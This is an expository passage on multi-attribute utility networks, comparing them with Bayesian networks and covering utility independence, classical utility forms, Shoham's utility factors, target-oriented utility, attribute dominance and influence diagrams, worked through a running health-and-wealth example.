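# Multi-attribute utility networks: what their nodes and links mean

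## Why draw a utility function as a network?

A multi-attribute utility network is a graph that represents how the parts of an outcome jointly determine how good that outcome is for someone. The nodes usually stand for features of the outcome, such as a patient's health or the price of a house, and the links stand for some relation between those features in the person's preferences. These networks are modeled on Bayesian networks, which are graphs that researchers in artificial intelligence use to store and reason with probabilities over many variables. From the mid-1990s, several of these researchers tried to do the same for utilities, and they developed a family of formalisms. *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gomez and Shenoy, 2010) lists five kinds of graph for breaking a utility function into smaller pieces, though the list is not complete.

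### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An attribute is a variable with two or more possible values. An outcome consists of one value for each attribute. If the only attributes are health (healthy or not) and wealth (wealthy or not), there are four outcomes.

People can seldom choose an outcome directly. They choose an action, which makes some outcomes more likely than others. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and the probabilities may express the person's own uncertainty. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome s, and the expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of p(s) × u(s) over all outcomes. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

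In this theory, utilities are derived from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a representation theorem which says that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no preference. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. A utility of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios between differences of utility are meaningful.

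Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, describes a way to assign utilities to outcomes. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the analyst asks the person what chance of getting the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting the in-between outcome for certain. That chance is the outcome's utility.

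The example that will run through what follows comes from Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | 5 | 2 |
| **Not healthy** | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the table's values by five puts them on Abbas's scale, as 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The 0.4 means that this person is indifferent between having health without wealth for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of both and a 60% chance of neither. Choosing the zero and the unit fixes two of the four numbers, so only the other two carry information. In general, N outcomes require N − 2 judgments.

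### Too many outcomes

The number of outcomes, N, doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, so 20 such attributes give 1,048,576 outcomes. Eliciting a utility function with no helpful structure would then take 1,048,574 separate judgments about gambles, which is more than anyone will make in an interview.

Even much smaller problems are hard. Bielza and her co-authors describe a decision model for treating jaundice in newborns, built for a public hospital in Madrid. Its utility function has 5,400 numbers to assess, and comparing every pair of cases instead would take 14,577,300 comparisons.

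Practitioners get round this by looking for structure in the preferences. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes assessing a ten-attribute utility function for the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde with a vice-president of one of its affiliates. Even with only two levels each, ten attributes give 1,024 outcomes. Keeney began by checking whether preferences over pairs of attributes stayed the same whatever the levels of the others, and in most cases they seemed to. During these checks, he also found that one attribute, the firm's ability to attract investment from shareholders, was redundant. The planning committee dropped it because retained earnings and pay already covered it.

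### How a Bayesian network does it for probability

Probability has the same problem of size, and drawing a network is a well-established solution there. The standard example is a story that the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* credits to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these networks. You have a burglar alarm at home. A burglary nearly always sets it off, and a minor earthquake sometimes does. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone you at work when they hear the alarm.

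That makes five yes-or-no variables and 32 combinations, so a full probability distribution takes 31 numbers (the last one follows, because they sum to 1). A Bayesian network replaces the big table with a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of arrows with no way to follow them back to the starting point, and a small table at each node. Here arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, and from the alarm to each neighbour's call. The parents of a node are the nodes that send arrows into it, and its table lists its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The lecture slides *Bayesian networks* give these:

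| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.95 with both, 0.94 with burglary only, 0.29 with earthquake only, 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 with alarm, 0.05 without |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 with alarm, 0.01 without |

The network needs ten numbers instead of 31. The probability of any combination is the product of one entry from each table. For example, the probability that the alarm is ringing and both neighbours call, with no burglary or earthquake, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.00063. The reduction is greater for larger problems. A network of 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 160 numbers.

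All of this depends on the missing arrows. No arrow runs from Mary's call to John's, although the two calls are far from independent. With the numbers above, a call from Mary raises the chance that John calls from about 5% to about 18%, because her call is evidence that the alarm went off. Once you know whether the alarm is ringing, though, her call doesn't change the chance that John calls, which is 90% if the alarm is ringing and 5% if it is not. The alarm therefore screens off each call from the other. In general, every node is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known.

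The test for reading all such facts off the graph is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). To apply it, we trace the paths between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. Fixing the middle variable blocks a path that runs through a chain, as from burglary through the alarm to John's call, or through a common cause, as from John's call through the alarm to Mary's. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) explains that a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, instead blocks the path until we fix it or one of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and then they are independent in any distribution that fits the graph.

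Under the collider rule, two independent variables can become dependent once you know something about their common effect. For example, burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but either can set off an alarm. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about 37%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability drops to about 0.3%, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

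An arrow only allows for dependence between two variables, so the network's substantive claims lie in the arrows it leaves out. The arrows in this network also represent causes, but that is an additional claim. Pearl and Russell, in their handbook article *Bayesian Networks*, point out that an arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent exactly the same probabilities. The two graphs differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes. Pumping smoke into a room does not start a fire, and only the graph with the arrow from fire to smoke predicts this correctly. Arrows that run against causation also tend to require more numbers. If you build the alarm network by starting from the neighbours' calls and working back to the burglary and the earthquake, you need 13 numbers instead of ten to represent the same distribution.

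The undirected version is called a Markov network, and its links have no arrowheads. Two groups of variables in it are independent given a third group whenever every path between them passes through the third. This criterion is much simpler than d-separation, as Koller, Friedman and colleagues note in *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*.

### Two kinds of independence for values

Copying any of this requires a notion of independence for utilities. The classical theory, for which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook is the usual reference, has more than one. Even in the table for health and wealth, one kind of independence holds while another fails.

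A set of attributes is utility independent of the rest when preferences over lotteries on that set do not change as the other attributes take different fixed values. Health passes this test. Being healthy beats being unhealthy for the wealthy person (5 against 1) and for the person without wealth (2 against 0). With only two levels of health, the better gamble is always the one with the higher chance of being healthy, so there is nothing else to check. Wealth passes too, with 5 against 2 and 1 against 0. The equivalent condition on the utility function is that it has the form

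u(X, Y) = f(Y) + g(Y) × h(X), with g always positive,

where X is the independent set and Y is everything else. Changing Y can shift and stretch the scale for X but cannot reorder anything on it. In the example, wealth stretches the value of health from 2 to 4.

*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 1997) describes utility independence as qualitative because it only compares numbers. That is right for attributes with two values, but too weak for attributes with three, where utility independence also constrains the relative spacing of the utilities. If fair health lies halfway in utility between bad and excellent health for a wealthy person, utility independence requires it to lie halfway for someone without wealth as well.

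Utility independence can also hold in only one direction. For someone who finds wealth a burden in illness, the bottom row of the table would be 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Health is still better at either level of wealth, so health is utility independent of wealth. But wealth is now good for this person in health and bad in illness, so wealth is not utility independent of health. Probabilistic independence always holds in both directions, so if John's call is independent of some variable, that variable is also independent of John's call.

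Additive independence is a much stronger condition, requiring that preferences depend only on the separate probabilities of each attribute (the marginals), not on how the attributes are correlated. Bacchus and Grove test the original table with two lotteries. The first gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. The second gives a probability of 1/2 of being healthy and wealthy and 1/2 of being neither. Both offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the first has expected utility (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2 and the second has (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2. This person prefers the lottery in which health and wealth occur together, so additive independence fails.

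Shoham observes that changing the 5 to a 3 fixes this. Health then adds 2 and wealth adds 1, whatever else the person has. The spread lottery is now worth (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/2, and the all-or-nothing lottery is worth the same, (3 + 0)/2 = 3/2. The change doesn't affect the ranking of the four outcomes, which is still both, health only, wealth only, neither. We would therefore have to watch this person choose between gambles, not just between guaranteed outcomes, to tell which table is right. Choosing a different zero and unit can't turn one table into the other, because it would stretch all the differences equally.

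### The three classical forms

Each independence condition implies a formula for the whole utility function. These formulas use an overall utility U, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a separate function Uᵢ for each attribute i, which runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. The constant kᵢ is the overall utility of having attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst.

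**Additive.** If all the attributes are additively independent,

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ,

with constants that sum to 1. The table with the 3 in it becomes U = ⅔h + ⅓w, where h and w are 1 for healthy and wealthy and 0 otherwise.

**Multiplicative.** If every subset of the attributes is utility independent of the remaining ones, the function is either additive or satisfies

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁U₁)(1 + kk₂U₂) … (1 + kkₙUₙ).

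The extra constant k requires no further judgment, because setting every attribute to its best level turns the formula into an equation for k. In the original table, k₁ is 0.4 and k₂ is 0.2, so k is 5 and the formula becomes 1 + 5U = (1 + 2h)(1 + w). Setting h = 1 and w = 0 gives U = 0.4, which matches k₁.

**Multilinear.** If each attribute on its own is utility independent of the rest, but larger subsets may not be, U is a sum of terms for single attributes, pairs, triples and so on, each with its own constant:

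U = Σ kᵢUᵢ + Σ kᵢⱼUᵢUⱼ + … + k₁₂…ₙU₁U₂…Uₙ.

For the original table, the multilinear form is 0.4h + 0.2w + 0.4hw, where the last term is the bonus for having both. With two attributes, this form covers the same cases as the additive and multiplicative forms together, but with three or more it is more general and takes far more work to specify.

How expensive depends on the number of levels. The following counts are for 20 attributes, after setting the zero and unit, and assume that we already know the best and worst level of each attribute:

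| Form | Numbers to assess, two levels each | Numbers to assess, five levels each |
|---|---|---|
| No independence | 1,048,574 | about 95 trillion |
| Multilinear | 1,048,574 | 1,048,634 |
| Multiplicative | 20 | 80 |
| Additive | 19 | 79 |

With yes-or-no attributes, the multilinear form needs as many numbers as the full utility function, because any function of yes-or-no variables can be written that way. Utility independence of the single attributes then only restricts the signs of some differences. With five levels per attribute, the form needs far fewer numbers than the full function, but still a million. The multiplicative and additive forms need few enough to be practical, but they require strong assumptions about the person's preferences. Abbas explains that mutual utility independence between health and wealth would require a person's attitudes to medical gambles to stay the same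 however rich they became, and their attitudes to financial gambles to stay the same however ill they became.

Some forms of utility function take almost no effort to specify, while another may take as much as a function with no structure. Real preferences probably fall somewhere in between, because some attributes interact but most pairs do not. A graph seems a natural way to record which pairs interact. Bacchus and Grove propose such a graph, using a weaker condition that requires additive independence only while the remaining attributes stay fixed.

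But the graph needs a rule for when to draw a link, and the analogy with probability doesn't supply one. Keeney and Raiffa compare the role of utility independence to that of probabilistic independence, but Shoham thinks the comparison is misleading. People who work with Bayesian networks agree on what it means to leave out the arrow between Mary's call and John's. In a utility network, a missing link could stand for different kinds of independence, and the choice affects which links are drawn. If it stands for additive independence, health and wealth need a link in the original table but not in the table with the 3. If it stands for utility independence in both directions, they don't need a link in either table.

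## What can a node stand for?

A link's meaning depends partly on what the nodes it joins stand for. In a Bayesian network this is fairly clear, because every node is a variable with a table of probabilities. In utility networks, researchers have used nodes to represent single attributes, groups of attributes, ingredients of satisfaction and events, or just to hold a table of utilities. A node's label often doesn't show which of these is meant, and one marked "health" could be almost any of them.

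### Attributes, alone and in groups

The simplest choice is to have each node stand for one attribute, as Bacchus and Grove do. Their health node has two values, healthy and not healthy, and no utility of its own. Their table assigns utilities to whole outcomes, which the nodes only describe. For example, the 5 in the table is the utility of the combination of health and wealth.

The theory puts few limits on what can be an attribute. Shoham points out that it could be the amount of sugar in a bundle of goods, or the reward someone experiences on a particular day of the week. An analyst must still choose which features to represent as nodes, and even in a graph without links, that choice reflects an assumption about what the person values directly. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about the view and the total cost. Maintenance is part of the total cost, so a separate node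 for it would count the same money twice. But if the buyer would enjoy telling friends how little the house costs to maintain, maintenance matters in its own right and should have a node.

A node can also stand for a group of attributes. If the group is utility independent of the other attributes, h(X) in the earlier formula summarizes the group as one number. Suppose health consists of mobility and freedom from pain. Let h be 1 for someone with both, 0.5 for someone who is free of pain but immobile, 0.4 for someone who is mobile but in pain, and 0 for someone with neither. If utility is 1 + 4h for a wealthy person and 2h for anyone else, the cases where h is 1 or 0 reproduce the table of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and a wealthy person who is free of pain but immobile gets 3. The eight outcomes would normally require six judgments, but with the grouping they require four, two for h and two for the table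 of health and wealth.

The graph of this example is a tree, with mobility and pain under health, and health and wealth under overall utility. In *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968), the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when preferences between guaranteed outcomes allow such groupings. Bernhard von Stengel extended the idea to lotteries in 1988 with what he called composition trees, in which a line means that one thing is part of another.

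It isn't obvious that the independent groups should fit into a tree, because two of them might overlap. Say that mobility and pain form one independent group, and pain and wealth form another. As long as every attribute matters, it then follows that each of the three attributes is independent too, and so is every pair, which means that the additive or multiplicative formula covers all three. Overlapping groups thus dissolve into smaller pieces, and the groups that remain are either nested or separate. (GAI networks, which come up later, also have groups of attributes as nodes, but there the overlaps stay.)

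### Shoham's utility factors

Shoham's nodes stand for what a person gets out of an outcome, while attributes describe the outcome itself. He builds the nodes from what he calls utility factors, the basic ingredients of a person's satisfaction.

The construction starts from the additive table, in which health adds 2 and wealth adds 1. Shoham calls such a utility function TIOLI, for "take it or leave it". Each factor xᵢ is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and

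u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ.

Dividing by the total puts the weights on a common scale, so health gets 2/3 and wealth gets 1/3. A factor that makes things worse has a negative weight, but replacing it with its absence ("no pain" instead of "pain") makes the weight positive. Shoham calls a set of weights that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 a utility distribution.

The last step is to give each set of factors a utility by adding up the weights of its members. Shoham imagines a person who values only owning three cars, a Rolls-Royce (weight 0.1), a Maserati (0.2) and a Ford (0.7). The set of non-British cars then has a utility of 0.9. These utilities are never negative, they total 1, and they add up over sets with no members in common, just as probabilities do. Shoham uses this to copy the arithmetic of Bayesian networks, including conditioning.

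He left open which preferences allow a utility distribution, and suspected that there was no neat condition. For yes-or-no attributes, additive independence is enough. Each attribute's term in the utility function takes only two values, so it equals a constant plus a fixed weight for "yes". Swapping "yes" and "no" where the weight is negative, dropping the constants and dividing the weights by their total gives a utility distribution, unless the person is indifferent to everything.

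The harder case is a person whose preferences are not additive. Shoham claims that factors exist for any utility function, and the original table shows how. Two factors can't reproduce the table on the scale from 0 to 1, because their weights would have to be 0.4 and 0.2, which don't sum to 1. A third factor, present only when the person is both healthy and wealthy, adds the missing weight of 0.4.

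A general method is to order the outcomes from worst to best and create one factor for each step up in utility. The factor's weight is the size of the step, and the factor is present in every outcome at or above that step. N outcomes therefore never need more than N − 1 factors, though some sets of outcomes need nearly that many. Since n factors have 2ⁿ combinations, N outcomes with different utilities need at least log₂N factors. This agrees with Shoham's statement that the number of factors ranges between logarithmic and linear in the number of states. For 20 yes-or-no attributes, the range is from 20 to 1,048,575 factors, so even if factors always exist, the network may not be compact.

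Applied to the original table, the recipe gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, whereas the earlier solution had 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both sets of factors and weights produce the same utility for every outcome, so choices between lotteries can't show which is right. One of the recipe's factors amounts to "being at least as well off as someone with wealth alone", which hardly seems like a basic ingredient of anyone's satisfaction. If factors are meant to be psychologically real, the evidence for them has to come from something other than choices.

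Each node in Shoham's network, such as "having money", "being admired by a loved one" or "owning a motorcycle", is a set of factors. Shoham says he doesn't know whether factors will turn out to be intuitive, but that nobody has to think about them one at a time. People who use Bayesian networks similarly reason about events such as "it rained", each of which covers a vast number of states of the world, rather than about complete states.

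### When a set of factors is also an event

"Owning a motorcycle" sounds like an event, and Shoham (1997) says this is not a coincidence. *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities* introduces the bi-distribution, which consists of a probability distribution over states and a utility distribution over factors. Undirected links between states and factors show which factors go with which states. Every state space with probabilities and utilities can be represented as a bi-distribution.

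The links let us translate between events and sets of factors. One exact way to do this is to map an event to the set of all factors present in every one of its states, and a set of factors to the event made up of all states in which every one of those factors is present. Shoham calls an event and a set of factors co-extensive when each maps to the other.

In the example with three factors, the event of being healthy covers two states, and the health factor is the only one present in both. That factor picks out the same two states, so here the event and the factor coincide. The bonus factor, for having both goods, picks out only the state of being healthy and wealthy. All three factors are present in that state, so translating it back gives all three rather than the bonus factor alone. The event of having exactly one of the two goods covers two states with no factor in common. An empty set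 of factors picks out every state, so translating back doesn't recover the event.

We need two sets of elements because probabilities add up over things that exclude one another, as states do, while utilities add up over things that a person can have together. In the earlier lottery, with an even chance of being healthy and wealthy or being neither, health and wealth each have a probability of 1/2, but the probability of having at least one of them is also 1/2, not 1. Adding the utilities of states doesn't work either. In the original table, health alone is worth 2 and wealth alone is worth 1, but someone who is sure to end up in one of these two states can't expect a utility of 3.

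Shoham concludes that in general one has to choose between elements that are additive in probability, which are states, and elements that are additive in utility, which are factors. An alternative is to pair every state with every factor and give each pair the product of the state's probability and the factor's utility. Expected utility is then the sum over the linked pairs. For the lottery that gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, the healthy and wealthy state contributes 1/4 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.25, the state with health alone contributes 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1, and the state with wealth alone contributes 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05. The total is 0.4, which matches the expected utility of 2 on the original scale. But as Shoham admits, these pairs don't typically correspond to anything intuitive.

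### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

A different line of work takes the resemblance literally and treats utility as the probability of an actual event. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, begin with a single attribute, money. A utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the same shape as a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So we can suppose that there is some random benchmark V, independent of the lottery X, with U(x) = P(V ≤ x). Then

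expected utility = Σ P(X = x) × P(V ≤ x) = P(X ≥ V),

which is the probability that the lottery does at least as well as the benchmark.

For example, suppose that salaries of 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 have utilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 1. These utilities are equivalent to the probabilities of reaching an uncertain target that is 40,000 with probability 0.2, 60,000 with probability 0.6 and 80,000 with probability 0.2. A coin toss between 40,000 and 80,000 reaches the target with probability 0.6, and a guaranteed 60,000 reaches it with probability 0.8, so the person prefers the guaranteed salary.

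The meaning of the benchmark is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three readings, but say that none completely convinces them. The benchmark could be the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold that the person must clear but doesn't know exactly, or what someone in that person's position could fairly expect.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that if a person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms (a standard set of conditions for rational choice), those choices cannot show whether the person is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. They also note that ordinary utilities are already probabilities of a sort, since the analyst elicits them as chances in a gamble. These are not the probabilities of any observable event, but introducing a target supplies such an event, namely meeting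 the target.

The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi describe two share portfolios that yield the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. That return is surely worth less when prices are rising fast, but the two portfolios would rank equally under an independent target. Letting the target depend on inflation solves this, but it goes beyond a utility function for returns alone. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) makes the general point that the target approach is broader than expected utility when dependence is allowed.

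When there are several attributes, each can have its own target. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (Bordley and Kirkwood, 2004) develops preference functions for this case. *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis* (Yan, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) restates the central definition, that a person is target-oriented if utility depends only on which targets the outcome meets. Each node then stands for the event that a target is met, and an ordinary Bayesian network can model these events.

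To see this, return to health and wealth, and suppose that neither target is known for certain. A job pays 60,000, which reaches the salary target with probability 0.8, and it leaves the person in fair health, which is good enough with probability 0.5. Arrows run from the two target nodes to a third node for overall success, and the probability table of that node consists of the utilities from the original table:

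| Health target | Salary target | Probability of this combination | Probability of overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | 0.4 | 1 |
| met | missed | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| missed | met | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| missed | missed | 0.1 | 0 |

The third column assumes that the two targets are independent. Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.4 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.52, which is the utility of the job. Another job pays 40,000 but keeps the person in good health, which suffices with probability 0.9. Its utility is only 0.472. In general the utility is

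0.4 × P(health target met) + 0.2 × P(salary target met) + 0.4 × P(both met),

which is the multilinear form from the previous section, with probabilities in place of the single-attribute utilities.

The targets may well depend on each other. If the person doesn't know whether they will have children, and children would raise both the income and the health they need, an arrow should run from "children" to each target node. For the first job, the probability of meeting both targets could then be as high as 0.5, and the utility would be 0.56. If one target tended to be high when the other was low, the utility could fall to 0.48. With the additive table, the utility would be 0.6 however the targets are correlated. *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2007) treats dependence as common in practice. A company developing a new product may have to match the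 best competitor on cost, quality and features, and it will be unsure about both the competitor's performance and its own.

Bordley and LiCalzi also consider pyramids of targets, where meeting the higher ones depends on meeting the lower ones. A house might be worth having if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both adequate. If the probabilities of meeting the price, location and facilities targets are independent and equal 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.74. Engineers calculate a machine's reliability from that of its parts in the same way, and Bordley and Kirkwood compare targets to components connected in series or in parallel.

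Event nodes may also make some disagreements easier to settle. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine a company whose finance officer thinks good performance means sufficient profit, while the operations officer thinks it means innovation and the sales officer thinks it means market share. If all three ultimately want long-run prosperity, they can argue about what it requires, which may be easier than settling a dispute over values. Bordley and LiCalzi distinguish this case from one in which each person has their own target, where the disagreement about values remains.

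A single target for the whole outcome is always available, because Castagnoli and Li Calzi's argument works for any outcomes that the person can rank. A network with several target nodes needs one target per attribute, and Tsetlin and Winkler (2006) show in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* that not every multi-attribute utility function has such a form. They distinguish this form from a stricter one in which the utility function is itself a joint cumulative distribution, so that utility is the probability of meeting every target at once.

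The original table fits even the stricter form. With probability 0.4 health alone is enough, with probability 0.2 wealth alone is enough, and with probability 0.4 the person needs both. These are also the weights of the three utility factors above. But suppose that health alone has a utility of 0.8 and wealth alone has 0.6, because each can largely replace the other. The first two probabilities would then have to add up to 1.4, which is impossible. The looser form can still represent this person, because its table for overall success can contain 0.8 and 0.6.

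The looser form cannot represent an interaction that changes direction, because the last term in the formula above gives meeting both targets a single weight, which is either positive or negative. For example, health and money might reinforce each other at low incomes, because travel requires some of both, and replace each other at high incomes, where money buys help at home.

An event also either happens or doesn't. Bordley and Kirkwood extend their method to cases where the size of a shortfall matters, and Yan and colleagues object that this contradicts the definition, which allows only two levels of utility for a single target. The objection seems right to the extent that a node with degrees of achievement is an attribute again rather than an event.

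### Borrowing the mathematics without the events

It is possible to use the likeness to probability without believing in targets. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, scale a utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then swap its role with that of the lottery's cumulative distribution F. Integration by parts gives

∫ U dF = 1 − ∫ F dU.

The last integral is the expected disutility, so expected utility and expected disutility always sum to 1. The certain equivalent of a lottery is the guaranteed amount that is exactly as good as the lottery. The swap also produces a counterpart to it, the aspiration equivalent, which is the amount that the lottery will exceed with a probability equal to the lottery's expected utility.

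In Abbas and Matheson's example, a risk-averse person faces a lottery between $0 and $200, with amounts near $100 the most likely. The expected utility is about 0.9. The certain equivalent is about $77, and the aspiration equivalent is about $44, which the lottery exceeds about 90% of the time. A manager could give an employee the aspiration equivalent as a target. Abbas and Matheson still treat the utilities as expressions of preference, and say they want to keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results. On their view, a utility of 0.4 doesn't mean that anything has a 40% chance of happening.

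For several attributes, Abbas and Howard (2005), in *Attribute Dominance Utility*, pick out a class of utility functions that can borrow much more from probability. The crucial condition is that utility is zero whenever any attribute is at its lowest level. Abbas adds two more in a set of slides, that utility stays between 0 and 1 and that it never falls when an attribute improves. Together they allow the analyst to split a utility function as one splits a joint distribution:

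U(x, y) = U(x, y_max) × [U(x, y) / U(x, y_max)].

The first factor, the utility of x when the other attribute is at its best, corresponds to a marginal probability, and the ratio corresponds to a conditional probability. Abbas illustrates this with a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. For this patient, either the worst quality of life or having no money to live on would be as bad as the worst possible outcome. Half the maximum consumption has a utility of 0.5 if quality of life is perfect. At that level of consumption, a quality of life halfway up the scale retains about 65% of that utility, so the two together have a utility of about 0.33.

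Independence is symmetric here, as it is for probabilities. If the ratio doesn't depend on x, utility is the product of a function of x and a function of y, so each attribute is utility independent of the other.

The condition is strict. The health and wealth table fails it, because health without wealth has a utility of 0.4, not zero. If all the attributes are yes-or-no, the only utility function that satisfies the condition assigns 1 to the outcome that has everything and 0 to all the others. The condition is more plausible for attributes that have many levels and an intolerable lowest level. Abbas suggests leg space, mileage and comfort as candidates.

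Even then, the likeness to a joint distribution is incomplete. Suppose that two attributes have levels 0, 1 and 2, and that utility is 0 if either is at 0, 0.8 at (1, 1), 0.9 at (1, 2), 0.95 at (2, 1) and 1 at (2, 2). This utility function satisfies all three conditions on the slides. But if its values were cumulative probabilities, the probability that both targets are exactly 2 would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.95 + 0.8 = −0.05. No pair of random targets could therefore have this distribution, although the marginal and conditional parts still multiply correctly.

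### Value nodes in influence diagrams

The influence diagram is the best-known graph that includes utilities, and its structure implies the least about them. It is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. Bielza and colleagues describe the usual conventions, in which rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain variables and diamonds for values. Arrows into ovals work as in any Bayesian network, and an arrow into a rectangle means that the person will have some piece of information when making the decision. A diamond contains a utility function, and the arrows into it only list the function's arguments.

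Arrows from health and wealth into a diamond mean that utility may depend on both. The diagram doesn't show whether either is good, whether they interact, or whether one matters only when the other is present. It would be the same for any utility table over health and wealth, including the original and additive ones. No arrows leave a value node, so it can't affect other nodes.

A diagram with several diamonds shows more of the preference structure, because the diamonds' values are added by convention and the links into each diamond show which variables its value depends on. Suppose that a treatment has side effects and may cure a disease. One diamond could depend on the treatment alone, and a second on both the treatment and the disease. If health and wealth each had a diamond, the diagram would fit the additive table and rule out the original one.

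On a scale from 0 to 1, the diamond for health and wealth has the same table as the "overall success" node would have if health and wealth were its parents. Replacing the diamond with an oval changes no calculation, but it changes the meaning of a number such as 0.4 from the worth of an outcome to the probability that something happens.

### How much depends on the choice?

Shoham advises readers not to worry about whether the nodes are events, sets of factors or both. He thinks the important question is how to interpret the links. The health and wealth example gives this some support. The lottery that spreads its probability evenly has an expected utility of 0.4, and the person makes the same choices, whether we calculate with attributes, factors, a target or a value node.

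Drawing links between nodes limits what the nodes can stand for. The undirected graphs of Bacchus and Grove, graphs of utility independence, and CP-nets all test for a link by changing one node while the others stay fixed. This test makes sense only if the nodes can vary separately. Abbas describes a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich whose attributes are the thickness of the bread, the peanut butter and the jelly, and also the ratio of peanut butter to jelly. That ratio can't change while the thicknesses of the peanut butter and jelly stay the same. The factor for being both healthy and wealthy has the same problem, because fixing health and wealth also fixes the factor. It can be a term in a sum, but it can't be a node in a graph that relies on holding everything else equal.

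Shoham's own networks also depend on which factors the nodes stand for. Their weights must add up to 1 over separate factors. Someone who treated health and wealth as the only two factors, and copied 0.4 and 0.2 from the table, would leave out the remaining 0.4. Combining probability and utility in one graph is even harder, because no single set of elements is generally additive in both. La Mura and Shoham write in *Expected Utility Networks* (1999) that reasoning about the two together takes more than joining two representations.

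The work on attribute dominance fits Shoham's advice better. Abbas uses single attributes as nodes both with and without the dominance condition. When the condition holds, independence is symmetric, and an arrow between two nodes with the same other parents can be reversed, as in a Bayesian network. Without the condition, one attribute can be independent of a second while the second depends on the first, and the direction of an arrow becomes a claim about preferences. Since the nodes stand for single attributes in both cases, a reader could not tell from the nodes how to interpret the arrows.

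## What do the arrows mean in Shoham's utility networks?

In Shoham's networks, an arrow runs from something a person cares about to something that serves it, such as from a love of art to a museum visit. Each node has a table of conditional utilities, where a Bayesian network has conditional probabilities. But "conditional utility" can mean two different things, and Shoham thinks only one of them can support such a network.

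### Two ways to condition a utility

Shoham imagines a program that plans meals for a man called John. The program might need the utility of beef as John's main course given that he had salmon mousse as a starter, or given that he is a vegetarian. Shoham calls the first sense of conditional utility objective, because the starter is a fact about the world, and the second subjective, because vegetarianism is a fact about John's preferences. Database researchers draw a similar distinction between updating a database to reflect a change in the world and revising it to reflect new knowledge about the world.

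Classical utility theory uses the objective sense, in which the analyst fixes one attribute and looks at the person's preferences over the others. Shoham thinks this sense is the least like conditional probability, and that this may be why it hasn't led to anything as useful as Bayesian networks. When we condition a probability on evidence, we rule out some states and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Learning what John had as a starter only tells us which part of his utility function to look at, just as learning that someone is wealthy tells us which column of the health and wealth table to read. It doesn't rule out anything he enjoys. But learning that John is a vegetarian rules out meat as a source of satisfaction, so the other things he enjoys now make up all of his satisfaction.

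For two sets of utility factors x and y, Shoham defines the subjective conditional utility as

u(x | y) = u(x ∩ y) / u(y),

where x ∩ y contains the factors that belong to both sets. It is the share of the person's utility that comes from x, on the supposition that all of it comes from y.

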